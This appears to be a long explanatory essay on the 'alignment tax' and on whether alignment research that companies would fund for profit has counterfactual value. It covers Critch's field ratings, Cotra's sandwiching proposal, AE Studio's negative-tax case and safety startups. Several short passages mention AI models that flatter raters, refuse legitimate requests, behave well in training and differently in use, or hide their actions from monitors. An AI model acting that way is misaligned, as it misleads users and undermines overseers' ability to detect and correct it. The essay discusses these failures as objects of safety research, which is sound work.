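# Profit, adoption and the value of alignment research

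## What the alignment tax is, and how adoption and counterfactual value differ

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems try to do what the people who build and use them intend. Some of this work improves products in ways customers like. For example, a company can train a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it politer, better at following instructions and easier to sell. Customers don't notice other alignment work, such as running a second program that checks every answer for signs of danger before the user gets it. This check slows each answer and adds to the computing bill.

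Profit alone gives the company a reason to do the training but not to run the check. Researchers disagree about what this means for their own work. Some conclude that they add little by working on methods that companies would develop for profit anyway. Others answer that cheap or profitable methods matter most, because those are the ones companies use. Still others want the costly methods ready before a law or a crisis creates demand for them. Much of the argument relies on a few terms that people use in different senses.

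### The tax and where the term came from

The alignment tax, or safety tax, is what developers give up by building an aligned system instead of the cheapest unaligned alternative. According to the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum with a long history of debate about alignment, this includes extra money, developers' time and computing, as well as lost performance. The wiki describes two limits. With no tax, an aligned system performs as well as an unaligned one, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one. With the maximum tax, aligning a system destroys all of its performance, so the only choice is between an unaligned system and no system. The real tax is presumably somewhere in between, though some people argue that it can be negative, meaning that a safety method makes a system more useful or profitable than it would be without the method.

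Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, used the term "alignment tax" in a 2019 talk called *Current work in AI alignment*. He described a possible tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent. The tax, in his words, is "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". Wiktionary's entry for the term has no earlier example, and according to the entry, Christiano credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

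Two years earlier, Yudkowsky (2017) had put a number on the idea in *Aligning adds time*, without using the word "tax". He compared two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but keeps its chance of success above 25%. The other takes every shortcut and ends up with an unaligned superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He expected the careful project to take at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. He argued mostly by analogy, noting that NASA has produced almost bug-free code at 100 times the cost per line and that rockets would be far cheaper to design if explosions did not matter. The 50% is a judgement about engineering projects in general, since no aligned superintelligence existed to measure.

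### Three kinds of cost, and a price for one of them

Jan Leike, who led a safety team at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into three kinds in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. A performance tax is a loss of ability compared with an unaligned baseline. A development tax is the effort and money that alignment takes, such as researchers' time, computing and pay for the people who rate answers. A time-to-deployment tax is the time it takes to make a trained model aligned enough to release.

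His example for the last two was InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model that OpenAI made from GPT-3 using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rate highly. Staff collected prompts and example answers, and trained the model to imitate the answers. Then they had people compare outputs, trained a separate "reward model" to predict those comparisons, and adjusted the original model until its answers scored well. (People sometimes rate flattery highly too, so RLHF can encourage sycophancy, where a model agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.) Leike's rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. The process took about nine months the first time. Later, with data and code to reuse, OpenAI could get a fairly good model in three months.

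A lower score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions, is hard to turn into money, so Leike proposed pricing the performance tax in computing. Suppose a model solves 80 of 100 programming problems before alignment training and 74 afterwards. The company could have the aligned model write two answers to each problem and keep the better one. If that brings the score back to 80, every problem now takes twice the computing, and the tax is 100%. In general, a model that needs T% more computing at the time of answering to regain its old performance carries a tax of T%. A model that needs four attempts on a tenth of its tasks, and one attempt on the rest, uses 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 4 = 1.3 times the original computing, which is a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case. That figure counts all four attempts as extra, although the unaligned model would have made one of them anyway.)

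This way of measuring the alignment tax fails when extra attempts don't help. If alignment training makes a model refuse some legitimate request every time, no amount of computing spent on more attempts will restore the lost ability.

How much tax a company can bear depends on how it uses the model. Leike thought that even a 10% tax might be prohibitive for a model that other firms reach through an API, the interface by which their software sends it requests, because those firms can easily switch suppliers. Suppose instead that a company uses AI systems internally to do the alignment research for a new model, and the computing for that research would cost 1% of the new model's development budget before any tax. A 1,000% tax would raise that to 11%, but the company might well pay it because no customer is comparing prices.

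### Paying the tax or reducing it

Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is to make developers willing to pay it. According to the EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry, this means persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate to pay it together. The other is to reduce the tax until developers will accept what remains, either by advancing the kinds of algorithm that are already easier to align or by making other algorithms easier to align.

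A developer's safety budget is the amount of usefulness, money or time it is willing to give up for safety. Outside pressure can change this budget. The researcher Andrew Critch uses "governance demand" for social or political pressure on developers to produce or avoid some effect, as distinct from what customers will pay for. A law requiring the answer check would be governance demand, and it would create a budget for the check at a company that had none. If an engineer made the check ten times faster, the budget would stay the same, but the tax might fall below it.

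The two responses can overlap. In a comment on Christiano's post *AI alignment landscape* (2019), Rohin Shah classed part of strategy and policy work as improving the ability to pay technical taxes and the rest as handling AI's effects on the world. He thought better coordination in general would often help with both.

Treating the tax as one number is also a simplification. In *Safety tax functions*, Cotton-Barratt (2024) lets it vary with how capable the technology is. If the tax is high at one level of capability and then falls away, alignment looks like a problem to be solved once, but if it takes a steady share of resources at every level, alignment looks more like an ongoing expense for developers.

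### Why the sign depends on the baseline

Leike counts InstructGPT's lower scores on some standard tests as a positive performance tax and its gain in usability as a negative one. During training, its scores fell on some tests of question answering and translation, and OpenAI recovered most but not all of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in. People still much preferred the result. In human evaluations, a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, even when GPT-3 had worked examples in its prompt.

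GPT-3 is an easy baseline to beat, however. It continued text and had no training in being helpful, so almost any practice in following instructions would have made it a better product. A company that cared only about sales could use RLHF to reward helpful answers and leave harm out of the ratings. A commenter raised this objection to *The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024), a post by the company AE Studio arguing that some safety methods also improve capability. The commenter argued that harmlessness training still imposes a tax compared with training a model only to be helpful. AE Studio replied that the gain in capability is integral to how RLHF works, and that the finished model differs from the base model in far more than what it refuses to say. Both claims can be true, since AE Studio was comparing the finished model with the base model, and the commenter was comparing it with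 a model trained only to be helpful.

Another commenter on the post separated three quantities that people call the alignment tax. All three concern either transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on something like the scale of the industrial revolution, or AI in general:

- the gap in difficulty between building the nearest safe transformative AI and the nearest dangerous one;
- the expected gap, meaning how much harder it is likely to be to build the transformative AI that people would plausibly build if it has to be safe than if it may be either safe or dangerous;
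- the average amount by which effort spent on alignment reduces the usefulness of AI in general.

Yudkowsky's comparison of a careful project with a careless one is an attempt to estimate the nearest-system gap, while InstructGPT's popularity is evidence about the average effect. The average effect can be negative while both gaps remain positive. Alignment work may make AI more useful on the whole, and a project that skips every precaution may still reach a dangerous system before a careful project reaches a safe one. The commenter thought it much too hasty to call that situation optimistic. AE Studio accepted that better capabilities from alignment research do not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than unsafe AI. Strong sales of well-behaved chatbots are therefore weak evidence about either gap.

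Papers that measure the tax on existing models also use different baselines, so their percentages are not interchangeable. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the pretrained model's score, so a model that rises from 70 to 73 has a tax of −3. *SAVeR²* (2026) uses an existing reasoning model, one that works through a problem in steps before answering, as its baseline and counts a rise in that model's score as no tax. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compare a safety-trained model with a counterpart that lacks the safety training. They ask both models harmless questions that sound sensitive and measure how often a judge finds the counterpart's answer more helpful.

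*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and defines the tax as an inevitable loss of general performance. This definition rules out a negative tax before any experiment has tested for one. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, takes the more useful approach of measuring safety and usefulness together, without assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

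The tax on alignment spending also depends on what else the money could buy. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* models competing developers who split their money between safety and performance, so spending more on one leaves less for the other. A reader of AE Studio's post similarly argued that if a real company knows a cheaper way to get the same gain in capability, money spent on alignment carries a positive tax even when the alignment method improves the model.

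### Adoption and counterfactual value

Adoption is the use of a method in systems that a developer trains or deploys, as opposed to its publication. It matters most at frontier companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models. A low alignment tax makes adoption more likely. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measures the tax by how complicated a technique is to implement and how much it reduces general capability. Its technique adds synthetic data to a company's existing training mix and needs no new algorithm, which gives engineers one less reason to reject it.

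Counterfactual value is the difference between what happens with a piece of research and what would have happened without it. Even a method used in every chatbot on the market would have almost no counterfactual value if another team would have produced it a few weeks later. Counterfactual value therefore depends on replaceability, the degree to which others would have done the same work, or filled the same post, anyway.

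Neglectedness measures how little effort a whole problem receives, now and in the expected future, relative to what it needs. A problem with ten people working on it today is not very neglected if companies are about to hire a thousand more. In the EA Forum post *Alignment and capabilities: what's the difference?*, the poster observes that AI companies want aligned systems because they are more useful, so it is unclear whether alignment is more neglected than work on capabilities.

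The answer may differ between parts of alignment. Companies will pay for politeness training, so a researcher who joins that effort is probably replaceable. Fewer people would build the answer check unasked, so a researcher who builds it is probably harder to replace. But that work changes nothing if no company ever runs the check and nobody learns anything from it that they can use elsewhere.

Whether a result is progress is a separate question from whether a given researcher should have spent time on it, though people often confuse the two. A result is progress if it lets people make systems safer, or understand how to, in a way they could not before. Whether the researcher chose well depends on what others would have done without her and what else she could have worked on. Suppose two teams are independently developing a method that stops a model from hiding its own mistakes, and one team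 finishes a month ahead of the other. The method is progress whichever team publishes it. Without the faster team, though, it would have arrived only a month later, and that month may be a small gain for several years of its members' work. A researcher can also have good reasons for choosing a problem that nobody else will work on, and still have no results after three years.

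## The case for discounting work that companies would do for profit

A self-driving car trained on dry roads must also work in rain. Carmakers can't sell many cars that fail in rain, so they will pay engineers to solve the problem. An outside researcher who works on it may publish something good, but the companies would probably have solved it without her. Andrew Critch used this example in a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He saw no chance that Uber, Google or Amazon would ignore the problem, so he thought one more idea about it would do nothing in particular to reduce the risk of human extinction.

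The general argument is that companies pay for research on a property when customers won't buy a product without it, so an outsider who does the same research changes little. Since few people work on the worst risks from AI, the argument goes, they should spend their time on research the market will not fund.

### Critch's scores

The fullest statement of this argument is in Critch's *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), a survey of ten fields. By existential safety he meant preventing AI from posing risks as bad as human extinction or worse. He scored each field out of ten for its helpfulness to that goal, judging by what the research was likely to be used for. Separate scores for neglect compared each field's technical progress with the progress he thought it needed, in 2015, in 2020 and, as a forecast, in 2030. He called the scores "entirely subjective"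 and said he had deferred to essentially nobody in choosing them. Seven of the ten fields show the pattern:

| Research area | What it covers | Helpfulness | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | Learning what people want, in a form that can guide an AI system | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Robustness | Keeping a system reliable when conditions differ from its training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
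| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems to interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Fairness | Making automated decisions fair by some definition | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable to people | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | Modelling and making group decisions with algorithms | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and institutions responsible for what their systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

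Preference learning includes the research behind RLHF. Critch thought the most likely use of preference learning was to model consumers just well enough to make products they want to use and advertisements they want to click on. Advertisers had always needed it, so he thought it was unlikely to be neglected. If a new way of training AI replaced reinforcement learning, he expected that preference learning for the new method would soon follow. He thought robustness was safe from neglect for a similar reason, which he called "myopic commercial incentives".

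The three fields that he expected to be least neglected by 2030 are also the three that he rated least helpful. But he didn't rate every field with commercial interest as unhelpful. He expected companies to take up interpretability during the 2020s, because engineers who can't understand their systems have trouble improving them, and he still gave it 8/10 for helpfulness. His low helpfulness scores for preference learning and robustness rest partly on a separate claim, disputed by Paul Christiano, that progress there mostly brings AI into use sooner. If companies will do the research anyway, it is likely to be less neglected, but that alone doesn't show that it is useless.

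Critch also separated the question of which fields need more ideas from that of where a person should learn. He gave preference learning and robustness 4/10 each for educational value, and he didn't want to discourage anyone who would think better about extinction after studying them. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he said he would send a researcher who was indifferent between robustness and transparency (roughly, interpretability) to transparency. He said a researcher who was indifferent between transparency and problems with many stakeholders should choose the stakeholder problems, provided she was making headway and it wouldn't ruin her career.

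### One user and many users

Critch expects companies to align one system with one customer because a system that does what its customer wants is easier to sell. He even counts the Netflix challenge, a competition to predict how viewers would rate films, as an alignment problem. In his account, academics neglected alignment for years because AI was not yet very profitable, and they took it up once companies needed it. He thinks concern about extinction had little to do with the change.

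Critch said that "stuff that's both hard and not profitable" will stay neglected. His main example is getting AI systems with different owners to cooperate. A government can make the self-driving cars of two rival companies follow the same rules on its roads, but no regulator has that power over the whole world. A system can also serve its owner perfectly while harming everyone else a little. Critch compares this to pollution. A driver gets to work on time and bears only a tiny share of the damage from her exhaust. If millions of AI systems did something similar for their owners, the total damage could be enormous, but no customer would have a faulty product to complain about.

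Blame is hard to assign in such cases, which weakens another source of pressure on companies, public anger. Critch's example is a patient who gets a large medical bill because nobody obtained the insurer's authorisation. The patient, the doctor, the insurer or the clerk who booked the appointment could have checked. None of them wanted this, and nobody in particular is at fault. Critch expects the public to be angry with AI companies over failures that are obviously theirs, and companies to respond, but he worries about failures that arise between companies, industries or countries.

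Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a reason to think that solving the profitable alignment problem makes the unprofitable ones more urgent. Once a person can safely hand tasks to a powerful AI system, its creators have a reason to sell copies and their rivals have a reason to build their own. Outsiders will also want a share of control over the system. On their account, many systems will soon be serving many people, and the designers may not have allowed for how those systems interact.

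People might still solve these problems without new technical methods. Critch and Krueger cite the Montreal Protocol as evidence for this view. Countries signed that 1987 treaty against chemicals that damage the ozone layer 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their evidence against it is the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the trading algorithms of competing firms made the stock market fall suddenly. They don't predict which example is the better guide, but they recommend preparing for the worse case. The ozone treaty is encouraging only if people have a similar amount of time to respond to AI.

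Christiano questioned the division itself in comments on Critch's survey. He pointed out that a firm or a government can use the same alignment methods as an individual, and that AI systems that represent people can take part in markets and democracies. Methods that companies develop for one customer might therefore help with problems that involve many parties. He also described a more direct benefit, which is that developers who can better control what their systems try to do can reduce the risk of very competent AI systems pursuing things that nobody wants.

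Critch replied that giving everyone a more powerful assistant doesn't automatically make society healthier and might hasten a destructive outcome. He wanted systems that serve their users and also fit into society, meaning that other people can see what the systems are doing and whether it is fair.

If Christiano is right, preference learning should score much higher for helpfulness. Its score for neglect could stay the same, because a company might still have done an outside researcher's work without her. He and Critch also agree more than Critch's scores suggest. Christiano considers improving the institutions that will have to deal with AI one of the most important things anyone can do, but he doubts that computer scientists are the best people to do it.

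### Leaving RLHF to product teams

Some participants in online debates have applied the argument to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They argue that AI companies will use RLHF whatever safety researchers do, because the companies need models that behave as they want. On this view, people who worry about catastrophe mostly expect RLHF to be insufficient, so they should leave it to the product teams and study how it will fail.

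Two possible failures come up often. A model might learn to please its raters without helping them, as in sycophancy. It might also acquire aims that happen to produce well-rated behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. A product team whose users are happy has little reason to look for either.

One reply is that safety researchers may try versions of RLHF that product teams would not. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tried to make a reward model's error rate extremely low. A company has no obvious reason to go that far for a chatbot that customers already like. Another is that RLHF can be worth working on, even if many others already do, if it matters enough to safety.

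Predicting what companies will fund is also hard. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* recalled an earlier argument that RLHF was unlikely to have a large commercial effect, since otherwise more people working on capabilities would already have taken it up. ChatGPT turned out to depend on it heavily. The companies' earlier lack of interest was a poor guide to how much they were about to spend.

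The same challenge applies to automated alignment research, in which AI systems help find ways to make other AI systems safe. OpenAI's safety researchers have pursued this. Critics can object that it also speeds up capabilities research, and one defence is that companies will automate machine-learning research anyway. But in that case the safety team could wait for the results and meanwhile work on interpretability or other techniques specific to safety. If companies wouldn't automate the research well without the safety team's help, then the team is speeding up capabilities research.

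This dilemma is most serious for tools that any researcher could use, such as a system that writes code and runs experiments. It is less serious for work on judging the results. A team trying to make a model more capable can usually test a new idea on benchmarks, but no benchmark can show in advance whether a proposal for aligning some future system will work, and the proposal may be wrong even if it convinces every reviewer. Companies will pay for the automated researcher, but they have less commercial reason to pay for ways of catching its plausible mistakes about alignment.

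### When a research area is too broad a category

These replies all depend on dividing a method into parts, and a whole research area is even harder to treat as one thing. Critch warned that he was rating existing areas, where groups were already publishing, and not where people might take them. The difference matters for robustness, for example, which he gave 1/10 for helpfulness even though he praised a 2018 paper by Tom Dietterich that connects robust AI with robust human organisations. The paper had only eight citations when Critch wrote, so the market had evidently not produced much similar work.

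He also divided research on side effects into preventing accidents in the user's own task and preventing harm to other people. He considered preventing harm to others more valuable, and gave the area only 4/10 because most researchers were studying accidents in the user's task. Customers have much more reason to pay for fewer accidents in their own tasks than for the protection of strangers.

A low score for an area therefore applies to its typical project. Suppose companies would complete 95 of the 100 projects in an area anyway. The average project then has little counterfactual value, but a researcher who chooses one of the other five may add a great deal. She needs a way to recognise those five, however, and nearly everyone is inclined to think their own project is among them.

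Alignment research has a similar division. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* distinguishes aligning systems more capable than humans from techniques that might work now but will predictably fail on such systems. The distinction matters because a company can sell today's model even if its alignment technique works only on that model.

### Cotra's answer on neglect

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in detail in 2021 for working close to the commercial frontier. She focused on "narrowly superhuman" models, which could do better than some group of people at a particular task. GPT-3, for example, was trained on so much text about illness that it could perhaps have given better health advice than strangers on the internet, but it tended to imitate those strangers instead. Cotra wanted researchers to find ways of getting the best advice out of such a model, even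 when the people training it knew less about the subject than it did.

One of her proposed experiments is called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than one group of people and worse than another. In translation, for example, they first train a model with feedback from people fluent in both English and French. Then they try to get equally good results using only people who are fluent in one language and barely know the other. These people can have help, such as other models that explain difficult terms or a way to split the problem among many workers. The researchers compare the result with the model trained on the bilingual speakers' feedback. If the methods work across many tasks, they might still work when no human expert is good enough to provide a comparison.

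Cotra anticipated the objection that this work is not neglected because many companies want useful AI. She agreed that companies were doing some of it and would do more. But a company that wants a good translator has no reason to make the problem harder by doing without fluent speakers. It will choose easy tasks, use tricks that work only in one domain, and stop when the product is good enough. It also has little use for a technique that would still work on a model 100 times larger. She thought most commercial money went into either specific applications, such as self-driving cars, or making general models bigger.

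She supported this with a rough estimate that companies might be spending, at the high end, hundreds of millions of dollars a year on projects using human demonstrations and feedback, compared with tens of millions for other alignment research. She also thought that without Christiano, an equivalent of the 2020 text-summarising project he led at OpenAI might not have appeared for another year or so.

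The spending estimate was a guess made before ChatGPT, so it isn't evidence that human feedback is neglected now. A year's delay is also a modest effect unless that year is unusually important. Her point about what companies leave out is more durable because it depends on what they need for a product, so a product team with ten times the money would still hire the fluent speakers.

Cotra also objected to judging a field by how many people work in it. She suggested that, for most people, the value of joining a field rises at first as it gets more crowded and only later falls. The first few researchers have nobody to learn from, nobody to hire and no audience for their results. She thought each new person in practical alignment work still made the next more useful, though she said this could change quickly. She also thought it mattered who did the work, because an engineer who uses human feedback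 to improve Facebook's news feed is less likely to keep returning to questions about much more capable systems than someone who took up the subject because of those questions.

She was closer to Critch on reliability. She argued that a company can avoid tasks that are hard for people to judge, but that any product has to be fairly reliable before customers will pay for it. She therefore saw no reason to think that reliability was the more neglected problem.

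### Whether companies would act in time

It matters when a method is developed, even if companies would eventually produce it anyway. Cotra expected most of the practical knowledge from her proposed work to emerge without it, but she thought getting that knowledge sooner was valuable, especially if very capable AI was coming soon and companies had little time to develop the knowledge at their own pace.

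Critch had a similar worry about the fields he expected to become profitable later. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he described a second wave of commercial interest, in transparency, fairness and accountability, and hoped it would arrive "before we destroy ourselves". In 2020 he saw no companies advertising for transparency engineers, but he expected people with those skills to be in high demand within ten years. Someone who entered the field early could do the work before there was a market for it, and could have methods ready if governments demanded them before customers did.

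According to *Why I expect successful narrow alignment*, alignment will probably attract huge resources if it becomes apparent that the problem is serious. But some failures might not become apparent early enough. A model could behave well during training because it had learned that it needed to, then act differently in use, and customers couldn't ask the company to fix the fault until they had seen it.

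Cotra thought that milder versions of this deception would probably appear first, in models too weak to cause a catastrophe, and that researchers could study them. In that case companies would also get a warning, and some might pay for a fix without waiting for outside researchers. If the warnings are hard to notice or come late, the companies' future spending is a much weaker reason for safety researchers to work on something else.

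## The case for methods that cost nothing or pay for themselves

Researchers can agree with Critch about what companies will pay for and still draw the opposite conclusion. If companies adopt whatever makes money, a safety researcher can try to invent methods that make money.

Competition gives a company a strong reason to drop a safety method that forces it to charge more, release later or sell a worse product than its rivals, and a method that no company uses protects nobody. The developers who worry least about danger may be the ones who most need a safety method, but they are also the least willing to give anything up for safety. So the best method would be one that even a company indifferent to safety would choose.

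Suppose ten companies train frontier models, and only three of them will accept a method that makes answers 10% more expensive. A second method gives half as much protection but raises profits, so all ten use it. If a disaster at any one of the companies would harm everyone, the second method may do more good, but only if it gives some protection against that disaster. For example, a method that makes chatbots more polite won't stop them from helping with a bioweapon, even if every company uses it.

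### AE Studio's case for a negative tax

In *The case for a negative alignment tax*, AE Studio assumes that companies will keep building more capable AI whatever safety researchers say, because there is so much money in it. It therefore looks for methods that make a system more capable through the same properties that make it aligned. The best imaginable method would remove all existential risk from AI and improve capabilities so much that nobody could compete without it, so companies would adopt it even without legal or moral pressure.

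AE Studio doesn't claim that anyone has such a method, and it thinks that advancing capabilities without one would be unwise. Its examples are much weaker, and the standard one is RLHF. Anthropic reported in 2022 that its alignment training improved the abilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some ability. If that pattern is general, a researcher who can only afford experiments on small models may measure a loss of ability that wouldn't occur in a frontier company's larger models.

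Another example is process supervision, which rewards a model for each good step of its reasoning as well as for the final answer. AE Studio cited OpenAI's o1 reasoning models as the strongest evidence that this helps with both capability and alignment. o1 did about four times better on a hard test of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a model into giving harmful answers. But a commenter pointed out that OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied in its public documentation that o1 used process supervision. The result shows that a model can become more capable and harder to trick at the same time, but not which part of the training was responsible.

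AE Studio is most excited about building agents that count other people's interests among their own goals, though this idea is more speculative. People prefer to work with an AI they can trust, so such an agent might also sell better.

Even a good method would leave a trade-off between capability and safety. Suppose a new technique raises a model's capability score from 70 to 80 and its safety score from 50 to 70. A company could weaken the safety part of the technique and get 85 for capability and 60 for safety. A company indifferent to safety would probably do that, but its model would still be safer than before.

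AE Studio returned to the argument in *Alignment can be the ‘clean energy’ of AI* (2025). Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30, so people who don't care about the climate buy them to save money. AE Studio hopes investment can do the same for alignment. One weakness of the analogy is that anyone can measure how much electricity a panel produces, but a company buying an AI system can't measure how the system would behave in a situation it has never encountered.

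The post lists ten papers as evidence that alignment methods can improve performance, but some support this claim much better than others. In one good example, a small model corrects a larger model's answers and makes them more helpful, harmless and honest. Another paper improves a model's planning by having it generate, combine and refine many possible solutions. This would help with a harmful plan as much as a harmless one, so it is hard to see why it counts as alignment. A third averages a model's parameters from before and after RLHF so that the model keeps more of its original abilities. This reduces a positive alignment tax but does not make it negative.

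The loose definition matters because AE Studio wants governments to give grants and computing credits to companies that use good alignment methods. A reader asked whether officials could tell real safety work from capabilities work that a company had relabelled to get the money. AE Studio has a stake in the answer because it wants public funding for the kind of neglected research it does. In *There should be more alignment driven startups*, it argues that more companies focused on AI safety would improve the chance of solving alignment.

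### What alignment researchers told AE Studio

AE Studio opened its 2024 argument with a survey of about 125 alignment researchers, nearly all of whom it found by posting on LessWrong (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*). Respondents rated statements on a five-point agreement scale. About 70% disagreed that "alignment research that has some probability of also advancing capabilities should not be done", and about 65% disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are "mutually exclusive goals". They also predicted how the community would answer, and greatly overestimated its hostility to capabilities work.

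The survey is good evidence that the taboo on such work was weaker than researchers believed, but it provides very little evidence about whether a negative tax exists. As one reader noted, "some probability" could be tiny, and two goals are mutually exclusive only if nobody can pursue both. So someone who thinks every safety method makes a model worse could disagree with both statements. Two respondents also said they found these questions unclear.

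Berg and colleagues suggest that researchers were relaxed about speeding up capabilities because capabilities were advancing so quickly anyway that alignment work would make little difference. This could be true even if every safety method were expensive. More than 60% of the respondents supported pausing or dramatically slowing AI development, so most weren't hoping for faster progress.

A reader of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gave up on the survey because it was too long. He guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and put a low value on their time. AE Studio replied that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work, about 75% had been doing it for more than a year, and some worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. That is a fair answer to the charge that they weren't real alignment researchers, but they chose to take part,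 so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

### Alignment windfalls

Elicit, a company that sells an AI research assistant, defines an alignment windfall as an investment that a company expects to increase its profits over the next 3 to 12 months and also to help align transformative AI. An alignment tax is a similar investment that loses money over that period. For example, a method that costs $2 million in spring and brings in $3 million by winter is a windfall, but it would be a tax if the $3 million took four years to come in.

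Elicit's main example is factored cognition, which means dividing a hard problem into small ones, solving each separately and combining the results. If a user asks whether a drug lowers blood pressure, one step might find the relevant trials, another might extract the results, and another might check whether each trial had a control group. A person can inspect any of these steps, and fairly small models can do them. If a problem is hard to divide, developers may still be able to divide the work of checking the answer.

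Elicit bases its steps on systematic reviews, in which researchers follow a set procedure to find and assess all the studies on a question. Its customers stake their reputations on the results, so they need more than a plausible answer. Elicit argues that this makes building a valuable product the same job as building a truthful, transparent system.

This argument came from a writer with an obvious commercial interest, who called Elicit the best example of an alignment windfall so far and ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs there. Elicit also works in a market where accuracy is unusually valuable. A company that sells chatbots for entertainment has much less reason to pay for steps that a person can check. Even in Elicit's market, a single large model might one day write an equally accurate review by itself. Competitors could then save time and computing by dropping the steps, which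 would make factored cognition a tax.

### Why companies might miss a profitable method

If a safety method would raise profits within a year, companies have a strong incentive to find it themselves. The more convincing a researcher's case that the method will make money, the less likely it seems that companies need her help.

Elicit replies that companies can only choose among the options they know. It says startups mostly make small improvements to what already works and look for whatever seems most promising over the next month or two. When a company finds something valuable, it tries to keep it secret. Academics have more freedom to explore ideas with no clear use, and they publish their results, but they often lack the data and computing power to test those ideas on large models.

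These explanations apply in different circumstances. A company is most likely not to know about a method that draws on knowledge its engineers lack, or that looks useless until somebody has worked on it for a year. It is unlikely to overlook a cheap way of getting more correct answers to mathematics problems, because its engineers measure accuracy on such problems all the time.

Impatience is a good explanation for why companies don't develop a profitable method themselves when it needs a long period of unprofitable work first. In the 1970s, for example, solar panels cost $100 per watt and were a bad deal for power companies, so other people had to pay for the research that made them cheap. An outside alignment researcher might similarly do the early work that makes an unprofitable method profitable. But Elicit's description of short planning cycles is mainly about startups, and a frontier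 company with its own research department can wait longer.

Secrecy strengthens the case for outside research only if more than one company matters. Suppose one company has privately found a way to make its agents more honest and more useful. An outsider who rediscovers the method adds nothing at that company, but she can give it to all the company's rivals by publishing. The rivals may have secretly found it too, though, and she has no good way to check before she spends a year on it.

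The best opportunities are therefore methods whose profits are hard to foresee but easy to recognise once someone has built a working example. A researcher who hopes to find one should have a reason to expect a profit that the companies' own engineers don't. A general belief that safe products sell well isn't enough, because the engineers know that too.

A 2026 criticism applies even if she succeeds. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that commercial incentives determine how much companies are willing to spend on safety. It also argues that outside work similar to what companies already do usually changes the overall level of safety very little, while policy advocacy and more ambitious methods can change it more. For example, a company might want its agent to make a serious mistake in no more than one task in 1,000. If an outsider's free tool achieves this, the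 company can move its own safety engineers to other work.

This is a serious problem for tools that replace work a company would otherwise do, but less so for methods that make further improvements cheaper. If halving the number of mistakes again used to cost $1 million and now costs $100,000, the company may decide to do it, even though its attitude to safety hasn't changed.

### Selling safety products

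Some recent defenders think that trying to sell safety work also improves it. In *The case for AGI safety products*, Hobbhahn supports products that are profitable and meaningfully increase the safety of AGI (artificial general intelligence). He uses "AGI" to mean systems that could competently run safety research projects that would take a human expert at least six months, and he is less sure that the argument applies to superintelligence. His examples include tools for monitoring AI agents, which companies can use now and may need even more for later systems.

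BlueDot Impact's *AI safety needs startups* adds other products, such as filters that block bad outputs while a model is running, model audits, and insurance that rewards safer models. It also argues that researchers can keep a project going for years by persuading funders and colleagues that it matters, without ever finding out whether anyone would use the results. A startup whose product nobody wants finds out quickly because nobody buys it.

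Hobbhahn published his essay when Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where he works, was becoming a public benefit corporation, a company that can make profits while pursuing a stated public purpose. He says that safety products are a good idea only if what customers want is close enough to what reduces extreme risks. Otherwise, he says, they are harmful because they draw people away from more useful work. *Why AI Safety should be for-profit?*, which collects arguments for and against selling safety, also records his worry that founders can easily justify each small step away from their original purpose.

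Sales are stronger evidence that a product works when customers can see its failures. If a monitoring tool keeps raising false alarms, customers will complain and the developers will fix it. But if it misses a model that is good at hiding what it is doing, customers may renew their contracts without noticing.

### When the safety part still costs extra

A method can be profitable overall even if the part that makes it safe is not. One commenter gave the example of an agent that thinks through the consequences of an action before taking it. A company might add this step to stop the agent from wasting money on plans that don't work. The agent could use the same step to consider whether a plan would hurt anyone, but this takes slightly longer. The company gets most of the profit without the ethical check, so the check still has a small positive tax.

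AE Studio agreed that methods like this don't have a negative tax, but disputed the same commenter's claim that the harmlessness part of RLHF has a cost. The commenter himself thought that raters without special instructions would probably reward decent answers as well as helpful ones, and that separating the two would take some extra effort. That may matter more for adoption than the exact sign of the tax, because a company indifferent to safety has little reason to pay to remove a safety feature, even if it has no reason to add one.

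Another commenter made the more theoretical objection that an agent will be worse at achieving one goal if it also has to serve another. AE Studio replied that designers should make other people's interests part of what the agent wants. This might stop the agent from treating safety as an obstacle, but an agent with two goals will still sometimes have to sacrifice some of one for the other.

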